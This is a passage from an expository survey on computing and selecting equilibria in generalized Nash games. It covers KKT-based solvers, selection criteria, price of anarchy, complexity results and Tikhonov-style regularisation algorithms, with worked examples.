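Every limit point is a solution if the Jacobian is non-singular at all the interior points the method could visit. The Jacobian can still be singular at the solution, as can happen with shared constraints, but convergence may then be slow in the final iterations. The resource game satisfies the condition, and so does Dreves's example in which minimising Θ can get stuck. In that example the Jacobian is singular when the multiplier is zero, and the interior-point method keeps the multiplier positive.

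Dreves, Facchinei, Andreas Fischer and Markus Herrich later combined the potential reduction method with LP-Newton, a fast local method that finds each step by solving a linear program. Their algorithm uses LP-Newton steps whenever these reduce the residual enough and potential reduction steps otherwise.

### How the methods compared

Dreves compared four ways of solving the KKT system on the same 57 runs.

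| Method | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Minimising Θ with general-purpose software | 36 |
| Minimising Θ with a Newton-type method adapted to kinks | 50 |
| Trust-region method on the slack system | 54 |
| Potential reduction | 56 |

On the 48 runs that the last three methods all solved, the adapted Newton method took 846 iterations in total, the trust-region method 1,633 and potential reduction 816. The adapted Newton method was the fastest on many problems, but it failed on all three transportation games in the set. Potential reduction solves smaller linear systems, which have one unknown per decision variable and none for the multipliers, so each iteration should generally take less computation.

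Dreves concludes that solving the KKT system is far more efficient than the penalty method. This comparison is less direct, because Facchinei and Kanzow used only some of these test problems and a different stopping rule. All these counts also depend on the starting points and parameters, and Facchinei and Kanzow found they could avoid some of their failures by tuning the initial penalties.

### Dropping assumptions

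More recent work has tried to remove the conditions the earlier methods rely on. Levenberg–Marquardt methods for piecewise smooth systems, published in 2024, aim to avoid assuming strict complementarity. The minimum of λ and −g consists of two smooth pieces, and these methods work with one piece at a time. They therefore need no derivative at the kink, but they still need an error bound.

Kim (2024), in *A First-Order Decomposition Algorithm for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, aims to do without EMFCQ and without assuming that the iterates or feasible sets are bounded. The method is first-order, meaning that it uses only gradients and solves no linear systems. The players take small gradient steps, each computing its own part, and then adjust their multipliers by the rule

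λ_i ← max{0, λ_i + g_i(x)/β_i},

where β_i is a positive constant. A violated constraint thus gains weight until the players respect it, and there is no penalty parameter to raise. Kim still assumes that each player's problem is convex in its own decision and that the gradients do not change too abruptly. Each player's cost must also tend to infinity whenever the joint decision does. The resource game fails this last condition unless the players' decisions have upper and lower bounds, because player 1's cost does not depend on x2.

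The convergence proof also has a gap. It requires every round to reduce all the players' Lagrangians (their costs plus their multiplier terms) simultaneously. Suppose two players choose numbers between −1 and 1 and have the costs x1x2 and −x1x2. This game meets the stated assumptions and has an equilibrium at (0, 0). But the two costs always sum to zero, so no step can reduce both, and the algorithm would search for one forever. The theorem therefore needs a further condition that rules out such conflicts.

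Convexity is the hardest assumption to give up, because the KKT conditions no longer guarantee a best response without it. Harwood and Papageorgiou (2025), in *Computing normalized Nash equilibria for generalized Nash games with nonconvex players*, avoid the KKT conditions altogether. Costs and feasible sets can be non-convex, and some decisions can be restricted to whole numbers. For a game with a common feasible set X, their method solves

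min Σ θ_i(x) − s over x ∈ X and s, subject to s ≤ Σ θ_i(y_i, x_-i) for every y ∈ X.

With the best choice of s for a given x, the objective equals the function V from the previous section. If the minimum of V is zero, the minimiser is a normalised equilibrium with equal weights. If the minimum is positive, no such equilibrium exists, although the game may still have other GNEs.

This is a semi-infinite program because it has finitely many variables but usually infinitely many constraints, one for each y. An algorithm can begin with a few of these constraints, solve the problem, add the constraint that the solution violates most, and repeat. Searching for an arbitrary GNE in the same way is harder because the set of alternatives y would change with x. This generality requires the algorithm to solve non-convex problems to global optimality along the way.

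If each player in the resource game must take the whole unit or nothing, for example, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are GNEs. Only (1, 0) is a normalised equilibrium, because its total cost is 0.25, compared with 1.25 at (0, 1). Harwood and Papageorgiou also studied games in which each player chooses items under a capacity limit, and were somewhat surprised to find that these games consistently had equilibria.

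### Which equilibrium a solver returns

Facchinei and Kanzow noticed that their penalty method seemed to reach the same equilibrium from every starting point, even in games with infinitely many, and thought it would be very valuable to understand why. For games in which all players have the same constraints, the smoothed penalty offers an explanation. It has the form

ρ_i (Σ max{0, g_k(x)}^γ + ε)^(1/γ),

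where the small positive number ε shrinks towards zero. Its gradient with respect to player i's decision is ρ_i times a combination of the constraint gradients, and the coefficients in that combination are the same for every player. The players' multipliers are therefore proportional to their penalties. If the penalties settle and the iterates converge, the limit is the normalised equilibrium for the weights 1/ρ_i, or one of them if there are several. Equal penalties lead to a v-GNE.

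This also means that the result can depend on the starting point after all. In Facchinei and Kanzow's program, every penalty starts at 1 and c_i = 0.1. If the resource game starts at (0, 0), both penalties rise to 10 and the method approaches (3/4, 1/4). At (1, 1), player 1 already has the amount it wants, so its cost has zero gradient and only player 2's penalty rises. The method then approaches (21/22, 1/22), which leaves player 2 with less than 5% of the resource. The rule that raises all penalties together would lead to (3/4, 1/4) from both starting points. Facchinei and Kanzow also saw one game converge to a different point when they changed the number of solver steps per round from 20 to 50.

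Dreves proves that if the players start the potential reduction method with equal multipliers and slacks for a shared constraint, these remain equal throughout, so the method can only find v-GNEs. Dreves therefore gave player i the initial multiplier 10 − i/N, so that the method could find other equilibria. The Levenberg–Marquardt method tends to return a solution near its starting point, as in the example that ended at (0.6, 0.4). None of these solvers takes a selection function φ as an input, so an operator can influence which equilibrium they find only indirectly, through penalties, initial multipliers and starting points.

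## The selection question: criteria, stakes and hardness (2007 onwards)

At the end of their 2007 survey, Facchinei and Kanzow asked what criteria make one equilibrium preferable to another and how to compute the preferable one.

The answer to the first question depends on what the equilibrium is for. A theorist may want to predict which equilibrium the players will reach by themselves, which is the older aim. An operator may want to prescribe the equilibrium that best serves the whole system, as in the broadband model, where there is nobody's behaviour to predict. Most later work on selection in engineering, including that of Benenati and colleagues, is also prescriptive.

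### Predicting the players' choice

Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) proposed two criteria for ordinary games. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player is better off in it. It risk-dominates another if it is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In a game with two players and two choices each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from switching away from it alone.

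The criteria can conflict. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Hunting hare earns a hunter 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag earns each hunter 4 if both do it, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. There are two pure equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium payoff-dominates. But a hunter who deviates alone loses only 1 from the stag equilibrium and 3 from the hare equilibrium. The products of the two hunters' losses are therefore 1 and 9, which makes the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in such cases, but Harsanyi later abandoned that position.

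Beck and Stein (2024), in *Semi-infinite models for equilibrium selection*, extended payoff dominance to generalised games and found that it rarely selects an equilibrium. The criterion requires an equilibrium that no player would exchange for another, and such an equilibrium seldom exists when players compete for a scarce resource. In the two-player resource game, for example, player 1's best equilibrium is (1, 0) and player 2's is (1/2, 1/2).

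Beck and Stein therefore ask for less. They keep every equilibrium that is nondominated, meaning that no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making another worse off. The following game has the same form as one of their examples:

- Player 1 minimises x1 subject to x1 ≥ x2² − 2.
- Player 2 minimises x2 subject to x2 ≥ x1² − 2.

Each player chooses the smallest number allowed, which gives four equilibria: (2, 2), (−1, −1) and, approximately, (0.62, −1.62) and (−1.62, 0.62). Both players have lower costs at each of the last three than at (2, 2), so the criterion excludes (2, 2), but it does not rank the other three. In the resource game it excludes nothing, because every move along the segment makes at least one player worse off.

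To select one equilibrium, Beck and Stein minimise a weighted sum of the players' costs, w_1θ_1 + … + w_Nθ_N, over the set of equilibria. In the resource game this gives Rosen's normalised equilibrium for the weights w, because neither player's cost depends on the other's decision. Beck and Stein leave the choice of weights open. Their method starts from a theory of what players would choose, but using it requires a prescriptive judgement about how much each player's cost should count.

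### Dreves's tracing procedure

Harsanyi's tracing procedure, published in 1975, gives a single prediction for almost all finite games. It starts from a common guess about what each player will do, and each player chooses a best response to that guess. The weight on the guess then falls gradually from 1 to 0, while the weight on the rivals' actual choices rises. The resulting path ends at the predicted equilibrium.

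Dreves (2018), in *How to Select a Solution in Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, adapted this idea to generalised games as a model of players looking for a compromise:

1. Find each player's favourite strategy, the one it would choose if it could dictate the game.
2. Let each player choose a best response to the others' favourite strategies. These responses are the starting point.
3. Solve a series of generalised games in which the players put less and less weight on the best possible strategies and more and more on the others' current ones.
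4. Take the limit of the solutions as the selected equilibrium.

One simple way to carry out these steps in the resource game is to let each player expect its rival to use (1 − t) times the rival's favourite amount plus t times its current amount. The favourite amounts are 1 and 1/2. For t below 1, each player takes everything it expects the other to leave:

x1 = 1 − (1 − t)/2 − t·x2,

x2 = 1 − (1 − t) − t·x1.

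The only solution is x1 = (1 + 2t)/(2 + 2t) and x2 = t/(2 + 2t).

| t | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 0.737 | 0.237 |
| approaching 1 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

At t = 1 the game is the original one and every point on the segment solves it, but the path leads to (3/4, 1/4), where each player is a quarter of a unit short of what they want. This point is also the v-GNE, though for a different reason. Doubling player 2's cost function moves the v-GNE to (2/3, 1/3) but does not change the path, because the best responses stay the same.

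The full procedure selects exactly one GNE under Dreves's assumptions. In *An algorithm for equilibrium selection in generalized Nash equilibrium problems*, Dreves (2019) turned this procedure into an algorithm that follows the path with Newton-type steps. The convergence proof assumes a unique path and three technical conditions, one of which is the EMFCQ from the penalty methods. The algorithm also performed well on several test problems that violate some of the assumptions.

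Like the penalty and Newton-type solvers, the procedure does not take a selection function φ as an input, so an operator who wants to minimise wear and tear in the resource game would still receive (3/4, 1/4). Using the procedure to predict behaviour would require evidence that real players reach compromises in this way, which a convergence proof cannot provide.

### What a good choice is worth

Two ratios measure how much depends on the choice of equilibrium. Both compare equilibria with the best feasible decision, whether or not that decision is an equilibrium. For a positive selection function φ,

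price of anarchy = (largest φ over the equilibria) / (smallest φ over all feasible decisions),

price of stability = (smallest φ over the equilibria) / (smallest φ over all feasible decisions).

In the resource game, let φ be the total cost, which is (1 − α)² + (α − 1/2)² at the equilibrium (α, 1 − α). It is 1/8 at α = 3/4 and rises to 1/4 at both ends of the segment. No feasible decision has a total cost below 1/8, so the price of stability is 1, and the operator loses nothing by requiring an equilibrium if the best one is selected. The price of anarchy is 2 because the worst equilibria have twice the minimum total cost.

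Selection can at most close the gap between these two ratios. If the price of stability is above 1, some loss remains even at the best equilibrium, and removing it requires changing the game, for example with a toll.

The choice of equilibrium matters more in the river-basin game than the v-GNE alone would suggest. The planner's total profit of 82.21 is available at a GNE, so the price of stability is 1, and the v-GNE's total profit is within half a per cent of the planner's. But suppose firm 3 alone produces 24.24 units. The reading at station 1 is then exactly at the limit of 100, so the other two firms cannot produce anything without breaking it. This is also a GNE, and the worst one, with a total profit of 57.34, or 70% of the planner's.

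The ratios need some care. If each player in the resource game also pays a fixed cost of 1, the price of anarchy drops from 2 to about 1.06, although the equilibria and the differences between them do not change. If φ measures wear and tear, its smallest feasible value is zero and neither ratio is defined.

### Efficiency when many users share one resource

Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, asked how inefficient equilibria can be across a whole class of games. N players divide a resource of size C, so their shares x_i are non-negative and add up to at most C. Each player's utility is concave and strictly increasing in its own share, and may also depend on the other shares. The total utility U is concave, is not negative when nobody receives anything, and never falls when a share grows. The resource game is outside this class because player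 2 wants only half a unit. The efficiency of an allocation is its total utility divided by the largest possible total.

Over this class the worst-case efficiency is zero for GNEs and for v-GNEs alike, and the best case is 1 for both. Kulkarni's argument first shows that linear utilities are the worst case. Let x be an equilibrium and x* the best allocation. Since U is concave,

U(x*) ≤ U(x) + ∇U(x)·(x* − x).

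If we replace every utility with a linear one that has the same gradient at x, then x is still an equilibrium, because the equilibrium conditions involve only gradients at x. The inequality implies that the efficiency of x in the linear game is no higher than in the original. We therefore need to study only linear games, and two small ones are enough to answer the question.

For GNEs, let the utilities be x1 and εx2, with ε small and positive. Both players always want more, so every split of the whole resource is a GNE. If player 2 gets all of it, total utility is εC, while the maximum is C, so the efficiency is ε.

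The v-GNE of this game gives everything to player 1 and is efficient. The v-GNE is also efficient whenever each player's utility depends only on its own share, because the pseudogradient is then −∇U and the VI is the optimality condition for maximising U. Kulkarni extends this result to games in which a player's share may affect individual rivals but not their combined utility.

Outside that subclass, v-GNEs can be just as bad. In a two-player version of Kulkarni's example, player 1's utility is εx1 and player 2's is x1 + 2εx2. Player 2 benefits greatly from player 1's use of the resource, but the VI includes only each player's marginal effect on its own utility. These effects are ε for player 1 and 2ε for player 2, so the v-GNE gives the whole resource to player 2. Total utility is then 2εC, compared with (1 + ε)C if player 1 had it all. For ε = 0.01, the v-GNE achieves about 2% of the maximum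 total utility.

Kulkarni concludes that the v-GNE is the better solution concept for such games, because other GNEs can be arbitrarily inefficient even where every v-GNE is efficient. This argument is reasonable if nobody chooses among the GNEs, but weaker if an operator does. Under Kulkarni's assumptions, every allocation that uses the whole resource is a GNE, because each player wants more and none is left. Some allocation that maximises U also uses the whole resource, since U never falls when a share grows. Every game in the class therefore has a fully efficient GNE and a price of stability of 1. In the last example this equilibrium is (C, 0), and a search restricted to v-GNEs would miss it.

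Kulkarni also considers ways to rule out the worst cases. If the partial derivatives of U always lie between two positive numbers a and b, every GNE has an efficiency of at least a/b. Another remedy is a reserve price, a charge per unit that discourages players who value the resource little. Suppose three players have utilities x1, 0.7x2 and 0.1x3. Without a charge, the worst GNE has an efficiency of 0.1. A charge of 0.5 makes player 3 withdraw and raises the worst-case efficiency to 0.7, and a charge of 0.8 leaves only player 1, with an efficiency of 1. But a charge above 1 makes all three withdraw and leaves the resource unused, so whoever sets it has to know roughly how much a unit is worth to the player who values it most.

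### Why the best equilibrium can be harder to find than any equilibrium

Finding the best equilibrium can be harder than finding any equilibrium, because the algorithm has to rule out better ones instead of stopping at the first it finds. Results on finite games, in which each player has a finite list of strategies and may randomise, show how large the difference in difficulty can be.

Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a finite game has a Nash equilibrium that gives every player at least a specified payoff. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding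 one would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved several results of this kind with a single construction, which they strengthened in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*. The construction turns a logical formula into a two-player game. For example, the formula "(a or not b) and (not a or b)" has two variables and two clauses, and is true if a and b are both true or both false. Each player can choose a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause or a fallback strategy f.

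Suppose the formula has n variables and some true-or-false assignment satisfies it. If both players pick at random among the n literals that are true under that assignment, each receives n − 1. A player who switches to a clause receives 0 when the rival's literal appears in that clause and n when it does not. Since the assignment makes at least one literal in every clause true, switching yields at most n − 1 on average, which is no improvement. If the assignment left some clause unsatisfied, switching to that clause would always yield n, and the players would not be in equilibrium. Other payoffs rule out every remaining combination except both players choosing f, which is always an equilibrium and gives each a tiny payoff ε.

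The example formula therefore produces three equilibria, one for each of its two satisfying assignments and one at f. Finding an equilibrium of such a game is trivial, because f is always one, but deciding whether a better one exists means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-complete.

Approximating the best total payoff is also hard. This payoff is 2(n − 1) if the formula is satisfiable and 2ε if it is not, where ε can be arbitrarily small. Conitzer and Sandholm conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of the best total payoff. The same holds for the payoff of the worse-off player.

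Finding one arbitrary equilibrium of a finite game is not known to be easy either. The problem is complete for the class PPAD, but there is much less evidence that PPAD-complete problems are hard than that NP-complete ones are. Predictive selection can be harder still. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, showed that carrying out Harsanyi and Selten's selection process is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. This makes the process hard to believe as an account of what players do in large games.

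All these theorems concern the worst case and exact equilibria in mixed strategies, and leave open how hard typical games are. They also apply to continuous games, because a mixed strategy is a list of probabilities and a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm's game is therefore also a jointly convex game with continuous decisions. Let φ be the probability that player 1 chooses f, which is linear. Its minimum over the equilibria is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and 1 if not. Optimal selection is therefore NP-hard for jointly convex games in general, even when φ is linear.

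### What monotone games avoid

This argument does not apply to monotone games, because their v-GNEs form a convex set and so cannot be separate points, one for each satisfying assignment, as Conitzer and Sandholm's equilibria are. If φ is also convex, every local minimum is global, so an algorithm can improve its answer step by step without examining exponentially many candidates.

Gilboa and Zemel found a similar contrast in finite games. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of strategies at random and privately recommends to each player its own strategy, which the player has no reason to reject. Linear inequalities describe the set of correlated equilibria, so the set is convex, and deciding whether one of them gives every player a specified payoff takes only polynomial time.

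φ has to be convex as well. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player gains what the other loses, are monotone, and linear programming solves them quickly. Yet Gilboa and Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a game has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most k strategies. The number of strategies in use is not a convex function.

Monotonicity does not guarantee an easy search over all GNEs, either. In the game with the constraints x1 ≥ x2² − 2 and x2 ≥ x1² − 2, the pseudogradient is the constant vector (1, 1), which satisfies the monotonicity inequality everywhere. All the cost and constraint functions are convex in both variables, yet the game has four isolated equilibria. If both players had to respect both constraints, the game would be jointly convex, and (−1, −1) would be its only v-GNE.

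Even a convex set of equilibria is awkward for standard optimisation software. Beck and Stein compare four ways to write "x is an equilibrium" as constraints, including the Nikaido–Isoda function and the KKT conditions. The Nikaido–Isoda formulation requires G(x) ≤ 0, where G is the players' total possible saving from unilateral changes. G is never negative at a feasible point, so no small move within the feasible set can make the inequality strict. Many convergence proofs require such a move to exist (the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition), and Beck and Stein show that all four formulations violate this condition at each of their feasible points.

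They therefore relax the problem to accept points that violate the equilibrium condition by up to a small tolerance, which the optimiser then uses to lower φ. In the resource game, an operator who minimises wear and tear subject to G(x) ≤ 0.01 would leave about 1% of the resource idle, although both players could use it.

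## The first selection algorithms: regularisation (2011 to 2026)

Regularisation adds a small multiple of φ to every player's cost, finds the equilibrium of the altered game, and then shrinks the multiple to zero. This selects an equilibrium without solving an optimisation problem that has equilibrium as a constraint. These algorithms need a monotone game and choose only among its v-GNEs.

### A convex problem without a usable description

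Minimising a convex φ over the v-GNEs of a monotone game is a convex problem. The v-GNEs are the points x in X that satisfy F(y)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X, and each of these inequalities defines a half-space, so the v-GNEs form a convex set. If φ is strongly convex and a v-GNE exists, there is exactly one minimiser.

However, there are infinitely many half-spaces. As Samadi and Yousefian (2023) point out in *Improved guarantees for optimal Nash equilibrium seeking and bilevel variational inequalities*, standard duality theory assumes finitely many constraints. One could merge them into a single constraint with the dual gap function,

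Gap(x) = max F(y)·(x − y) over y in X,

which is zero at the v-GNEs and positive elsewhere in X. But this has the same defect as the Nikaido–Isoda formulation, since no point of X satisfies Gap(x) ≤ 0 strictly.

In a simple example, two players share one unit of a resource. Each chooses x_i in [0, 1], subject to x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and both have the cost (x1 + x2 − 1)²/2, which penalises any unused part. Either player can take up what the other leaves, so the equilibria are the points with x1 + x2 = 1. Both costs are at their minimum there, so neither player would gain from a looser limit. All the multipliers are therefore zero, and every equilibrium is a v-GNE.

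Suppose the operator wants to spread the use evenly and sets φ = (x1² + x2²)/2. The best equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2), and Gap(x) = (1 − x1 − x2)²/4. At (1/2, 1/2) the operator could lower φ by using less of the resource, and only the constraint Gap(x) ≤ 0 prevents this. But the gradient of Gap is zero at that point, so no multiplier can balance the gradient of φ. The KKT conditions therefore fail at the solution, and software that searches for KKT points would miss it.

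### Tikhonov regularisation

Andrey Tikhonov proposed regularisation in 1963 for ill-posed problems, such as those with more than one solution. Anatoly Bakushinskii and Boris Polyak applied it to VIs in 1974. For equilibrium selection, the method is:

1. Choose a positive number ε.
2. Solve the VI of F + ε∇φ over X, and call the solution x_ε.
3. Reduce ε and return to step 2.

The map F + ε∇φ is the pseudogradient of a game in which player i has the cost θ_i + εφ. If φ is strongly convex, this game is strongly monotone and has exactly one v-GNE, even if the original game has infinitely many.

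To see why x_ε approaches the right equilibrium, let x* be any v-GNE of the original game. Since x_ε solves the altered VI,

F(x_ε)·(x* − x_ε) + ε∇φ(x_ε)·(x* − x_ε) ≥ 0.

Monotonicity and the original VI at x* give F(x_ε)·(x_ε − x*) ≥ F(x*)·(x_ε − x*) ≥ 0, so the first term above is at most zero. The second term is therefore at least zero, and because φ is convex,

φ(x*) ≥ φ(x_ε) + ∇φ(x_ε)·(x* − x_ε) ≥ φ(x_ε).

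Hence φ is no higher at x_ε than at the best v-GNE. If X is bounded, the points x_ε have at least one limit point as ε goes to zero. The extra term vanishes in the limit, so any such limit point solves the original VI and is therefore a v-GNE. Since φ is no higher there than at the best v-GNE, the limit point is optimal.

In the common-cost game, the altered conditions are x1 + x2 − 1 + εx1 = 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 + εx2 = 0. The solution is x1 = x2 = 1/(2 + ε).

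| ε | x1 = x2 | Unused resource | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.476 | 0.048 | 0.227 |
| 0.01 | 0.4975 | 0.005 | 0.2475 |
| approaching 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

For every positive ε, the players leave some of the resource unused and φ is below its best equilibrium value, as expected from the proof. The result depends on φ. With φ = (x1² + 3x2²)/2, the solution is (3, 1)/(4 + 3ε), which tends to (3/4, 1/4) as ε tends to 0.

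Yin, Shanbhag and Mehta (2011) and Kannan and Shanbhag (2012) used the method for monotone games with φ = ‖x‖²/2. This choice selects the v-GNE closest to the origin, whether or not that point is good for the system. With φ = ‖x − x_r‖²/2, the method selects the v-GNE closest to a reference point x_r, such as the normal operating point of a power grid.

### Selection in power-control games

Gesualdo Scutari, Francisco Facchinei, Jong-Shi Pang and Lorenzo Lampariello extended selection to more general criteria in two papers on wireless networks (2012 and 2014). In a power-control game, each player is a transmitter paired with a receiver. The transmitter divides its power among several channels to maximise its data rate, and the other players' signals act as noise. Each player has its own power budget, so the players share no constraints.

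A two-player example shows how much the choice of equilibrium can matter. Suppose each player divides one unit of power between two channels, the background noise on each channel is 0.1, and each receiver picks up both transmitters equally strongly. A player's best response is to equalise the total power on the two channels. Therefore, for any a between 0 and 1, the players are in equilibrium when player 1 puts a on channel 1 and 1 − a on channel 2, and player 2 does the reverse.

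The data rate on a channel is log2(1 + signal/noise), where the noise includes the rival's signal. Each player achieves a total rate of about 1.75 if both split their power evenly, and about 3.46 if each takes a separate channel. But neither can gain by moving away from the even split while the other keeps to it. *Fast and Optimal Power Control Games in Multiuser MIMO Networks* (2014) notes that equilibria of power-control games need not be Pareto optimal, so another allocation may help some players without hurting any.

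The obvious criterion, the combined rate, is unsuitable for regularisation here. It is lowest at the even split and highest at the two ends of the segment, so its negative is not convex. A linear φ works, such as the power player 1 puts on channel 2 plus the power player 2 puts on channel 1. This φ is smallest at the equilibrium where player 1 has channel 1 to itself.

A linear φ adds no curvature, so the altered game may still have many equilibria. The approach of Scutari and his co-authors handles this with a proximal term. According to *A Semi-Decentralized Tikhonov-based Algorithm for Optimal Generalized Nash Equilibrium Selection*, it writes selection as a nested VI, which asks for a solution x of the players' VI such that

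∇φ(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every other solution y.

Step k of the algorithm then approximately solves the VI of

F(x) + γ_k∇φ(x) + α(x − x^k),

where x^k is the previous result and α is a fixed positive number. The last term makes each sub-problem strongly monotone and fades as the iterates settle. The weights γ_k must tend to zero, but their sum must be infinite so that φ can still move the iterates over any distance. If X is bounded, it is enough for the errors in the approximate solutions to shrink faster than γ_k.

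Requiring monotonicity severely limits which wireless networks the method covers. In the two-player example, if the receivers pick up the rival's signal less strongly than their own, the even split is the only equilibrium, so there is nothing to select. If they pick it up more strongly, there are three isolated equilibria: the even split and the two ways of taking separate channels. This set is not convex, so the game is not monotone and the convergence proof does not apply. *Secure Transmissions Using Artificial Noise in MIMO Wiretap Interference Channel* (2016) adds a proximal term to make a wireless game monotone before regularising it, but acknowledges the possible objection that this creates a new game with different solutions.

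### One loop instead of two

In *A Method with Convergence Rates for Optimization Problems with Variational Inequality Constraints*, Kaushik and Yousefian (2020) identify two drawbacks of solving one regularised VI after another: the sub-problems become harder as ε shrinks, and nobody knew how many iterations the whole process would take.

The common-cost game shows why the sub-problems become harder as ε shrinks. Suppose each player repeatedly moves against the gradient of its altered cost with a step size of 1/2. Each step multiplies the difference x1 − x2 by 1 − ε/2. Reducing the difference by 99% takes about 90 steps when ε = 0.1, 920 when ε = 0.01 and 9,200 when ε = 0.001. Only φ distinguishes between the equilibria, so progress towards the best one is slow when φ has a small weight. Starting each sub-problem from the previous solution saves much of this work.

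Kaushik and Yousefian's method reduces the weight after every step, without waiting for a sub-problem to converge:

x^(k+1) = P_X[x^k − γ_k(F(x^k) + ε_k∇φ(x^k))].

Here P_X[z] is the point of X closest to z. The step size γ_k is proportional to 1/√(k+1), and ε_k is proportional to 1/(k+1)^b for some b between 0 and 1/2. The method returns a weighted average of the iterates. The full version updates one randomly chosen player at a time.

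If X is bounded, the expected error in φ after K steps is at most a constant times 1/K^(1/2−b), and the expected gap is at most a constant times 1/K^b. A larger b makes the weight on φ shrink faster, which brings the players closer to equilibrium but leaves less time to improve φ. With b = 1/4, both bounds are of order 1/K^(1/4). These were the first convergence rates for this kind of problem.

Samadi and Yousefian improved them with an extragradient method, which takes a trial step and then repeats the step from x^k using the gradients at the trial point:

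y^(k+1) = P_X[x^k − γ(F(x^k) + ε_k∇φ(x^k))],

x^(k+1) = P_X[x^k − γ(F(y^(k+1)) + ε_k∇φ(y^(k+1)))].

The step size γ is now constant, but F and ∇φ must be Lipschitz continuous (their rate of change must be bounded). The last column of the table gives the number of iterations needed to bring both bounds down to 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Selection function | Bound on error in φ | Bound on gap | Iterations for 0.01 |
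|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and Yousefian | convex | 1/K^(1/4) | 1/K^(1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| Samadi and Yousefian | convex, smooth | 1/K^(1/2) | 1/K^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Samadi and Yousefian | strongly convex, smooth | 1/K | 1/K | 100 |

These rates give limited information about the distance to the best equilibrium, because they bound φ only from above. When the players are not yet at an equilibrium, φ can also be below its best equilibrium value, even if the gap is small. At (0.49, 0.49) in the common-cost game, the gap is 0.0001, but 2% of the resource is unused and φ is 0.0099 below its best equilibrium value, about a hundred times the gap.

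A condition called weak sharpness gives stronger results. In its simplest form, it requires a positive number α such that

F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ α · dist(x, E) for every x in X and every x* in E,

where E is the set of v-GNEs. Leaving E must therefore be costly to first order. If α is available and φ is strongly convex, a fixed weight of at most α/(2‖∇φ(x*)‖), with x* the best equilibrium, leads to the exact solution, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration.

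In Shikhman's game, the players' costs are −x1 and −x2, and every split of one unit with x1 ≥ x2 is a v-GNE. The game satisfies the condition with α = √2. For φ = (x1² + x2²)/2 the threshold is 1, so any fixed weight up to 1 selects (1/2, 1/2) exactly. The common-cost game fails the condition because F is zero at every equilibrium. Leaving the equilibrium set therefore does not raise the common cost to first order, and x_ε differs from the best equilibrium for every positive ε.

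Samadi and Yousefian also consider non-convex selection functions, which arise when an analyst wants the worst equilibrium to calculate the price of anarchy. Their method takes a gradient step on the function and then approximately projects the result onto the set of v-GNEs. This projection is a selection problem with half the squared distance as a strongly convex φ, so the single-loop method can solve it. Under weak sharpness, the method is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, so it could stop before the worst equilibrium and underestimate the price of anarchy.

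In *An inertial iteratively regularized extragradient method for bilevel variational inequality problems*, Alves, Chen and Fukuda (2025) try to speed up these methods by adding inertia, so that each step continues part of the previous movement. They tested their method on a zero-sum game whose equilibria have x2 = 10 and x1 anywhere between 11 and 60. It converged to (11, 10), as did Samadi and Yousefian's method, but was significantly faster.

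### Shared constraints and the cost of an inner loop

The single-loop methods project onto X at every step. When X includes shared constraints, each projection requires solving one problem in all the players' variables, which is difficult to divide among them. Multipliers can separate the players' projections, but the multipliers have no fixed upper limit, and the rates above assume a bounded set.

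In 2023 Emilio Benenati, Wicak Ananduta and Sergio Grammatico adapted the two-loop approach to games with linear shared constraints. In *A Semi-Decentralized Tikhonov-based Algorithm for Optimal Generalized Nash Equilibrium Selection*, each player keeps its decision x_i, its own copy λ_i of the shared multipliers, and an auxiliary variable ν_i that helps bring the copies into agreement. The outer loop uses the same γ_k and α terms as the power-control algorithm, but applies them to all three kinds of variable. An inner iteration has three parts:

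1. Each player receives its neighbours' current variables and its own part of ∇φ from a coordinator.
2. Each player updates x_i and ν_i, exchanges the new ν_i with its neighbours, and then updates λ_i.
3. The coordinator collects the new variables and calculates ∇φ. It ends the inner loop if the last change was small enough.

Every inner iteration thus requires two exchanges between neighbours and a round trip to the coordinator. Because α is fixed, the sub-problems do not become harder as γ_k shrinks, and each iteration multiplies the error by at most a constant below 1. If that constant were 0.9, each additional decimal place of accuracy would take about 22 iterations.

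However, the sub-problems must be solved with increasing accuracy. The convergence theorem requires exact solutions from some point on, which would take infinitely many inner iterations. The power-control work has a weaker condition on the errors, but it applies only to bounded sets. Benenati and his co-authors argue that the multipliers stay bounded in practice. The hybrid steepest descent method, a single-loop alternative, needs only one iteration for each value of the weight on φ.

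They compared the two methods on 100 random games with ten players and five variables per player. The methods converged at similar speeds when every inner iteration was counted, because the inner loop converged fast enough to make up for the extra layer. The Tikhonov method needed more careful tuning. Reducing γ_k slowly gave a lower φ but left the players further from equilibrium, and tightening the inner tolerance too quickly could prevent convergence. The runs lasted up to about a million iterations, which would take almost three hours at ten milliseconds each. That could be acceptable for planning the next day's electricity use but not for real-time control.

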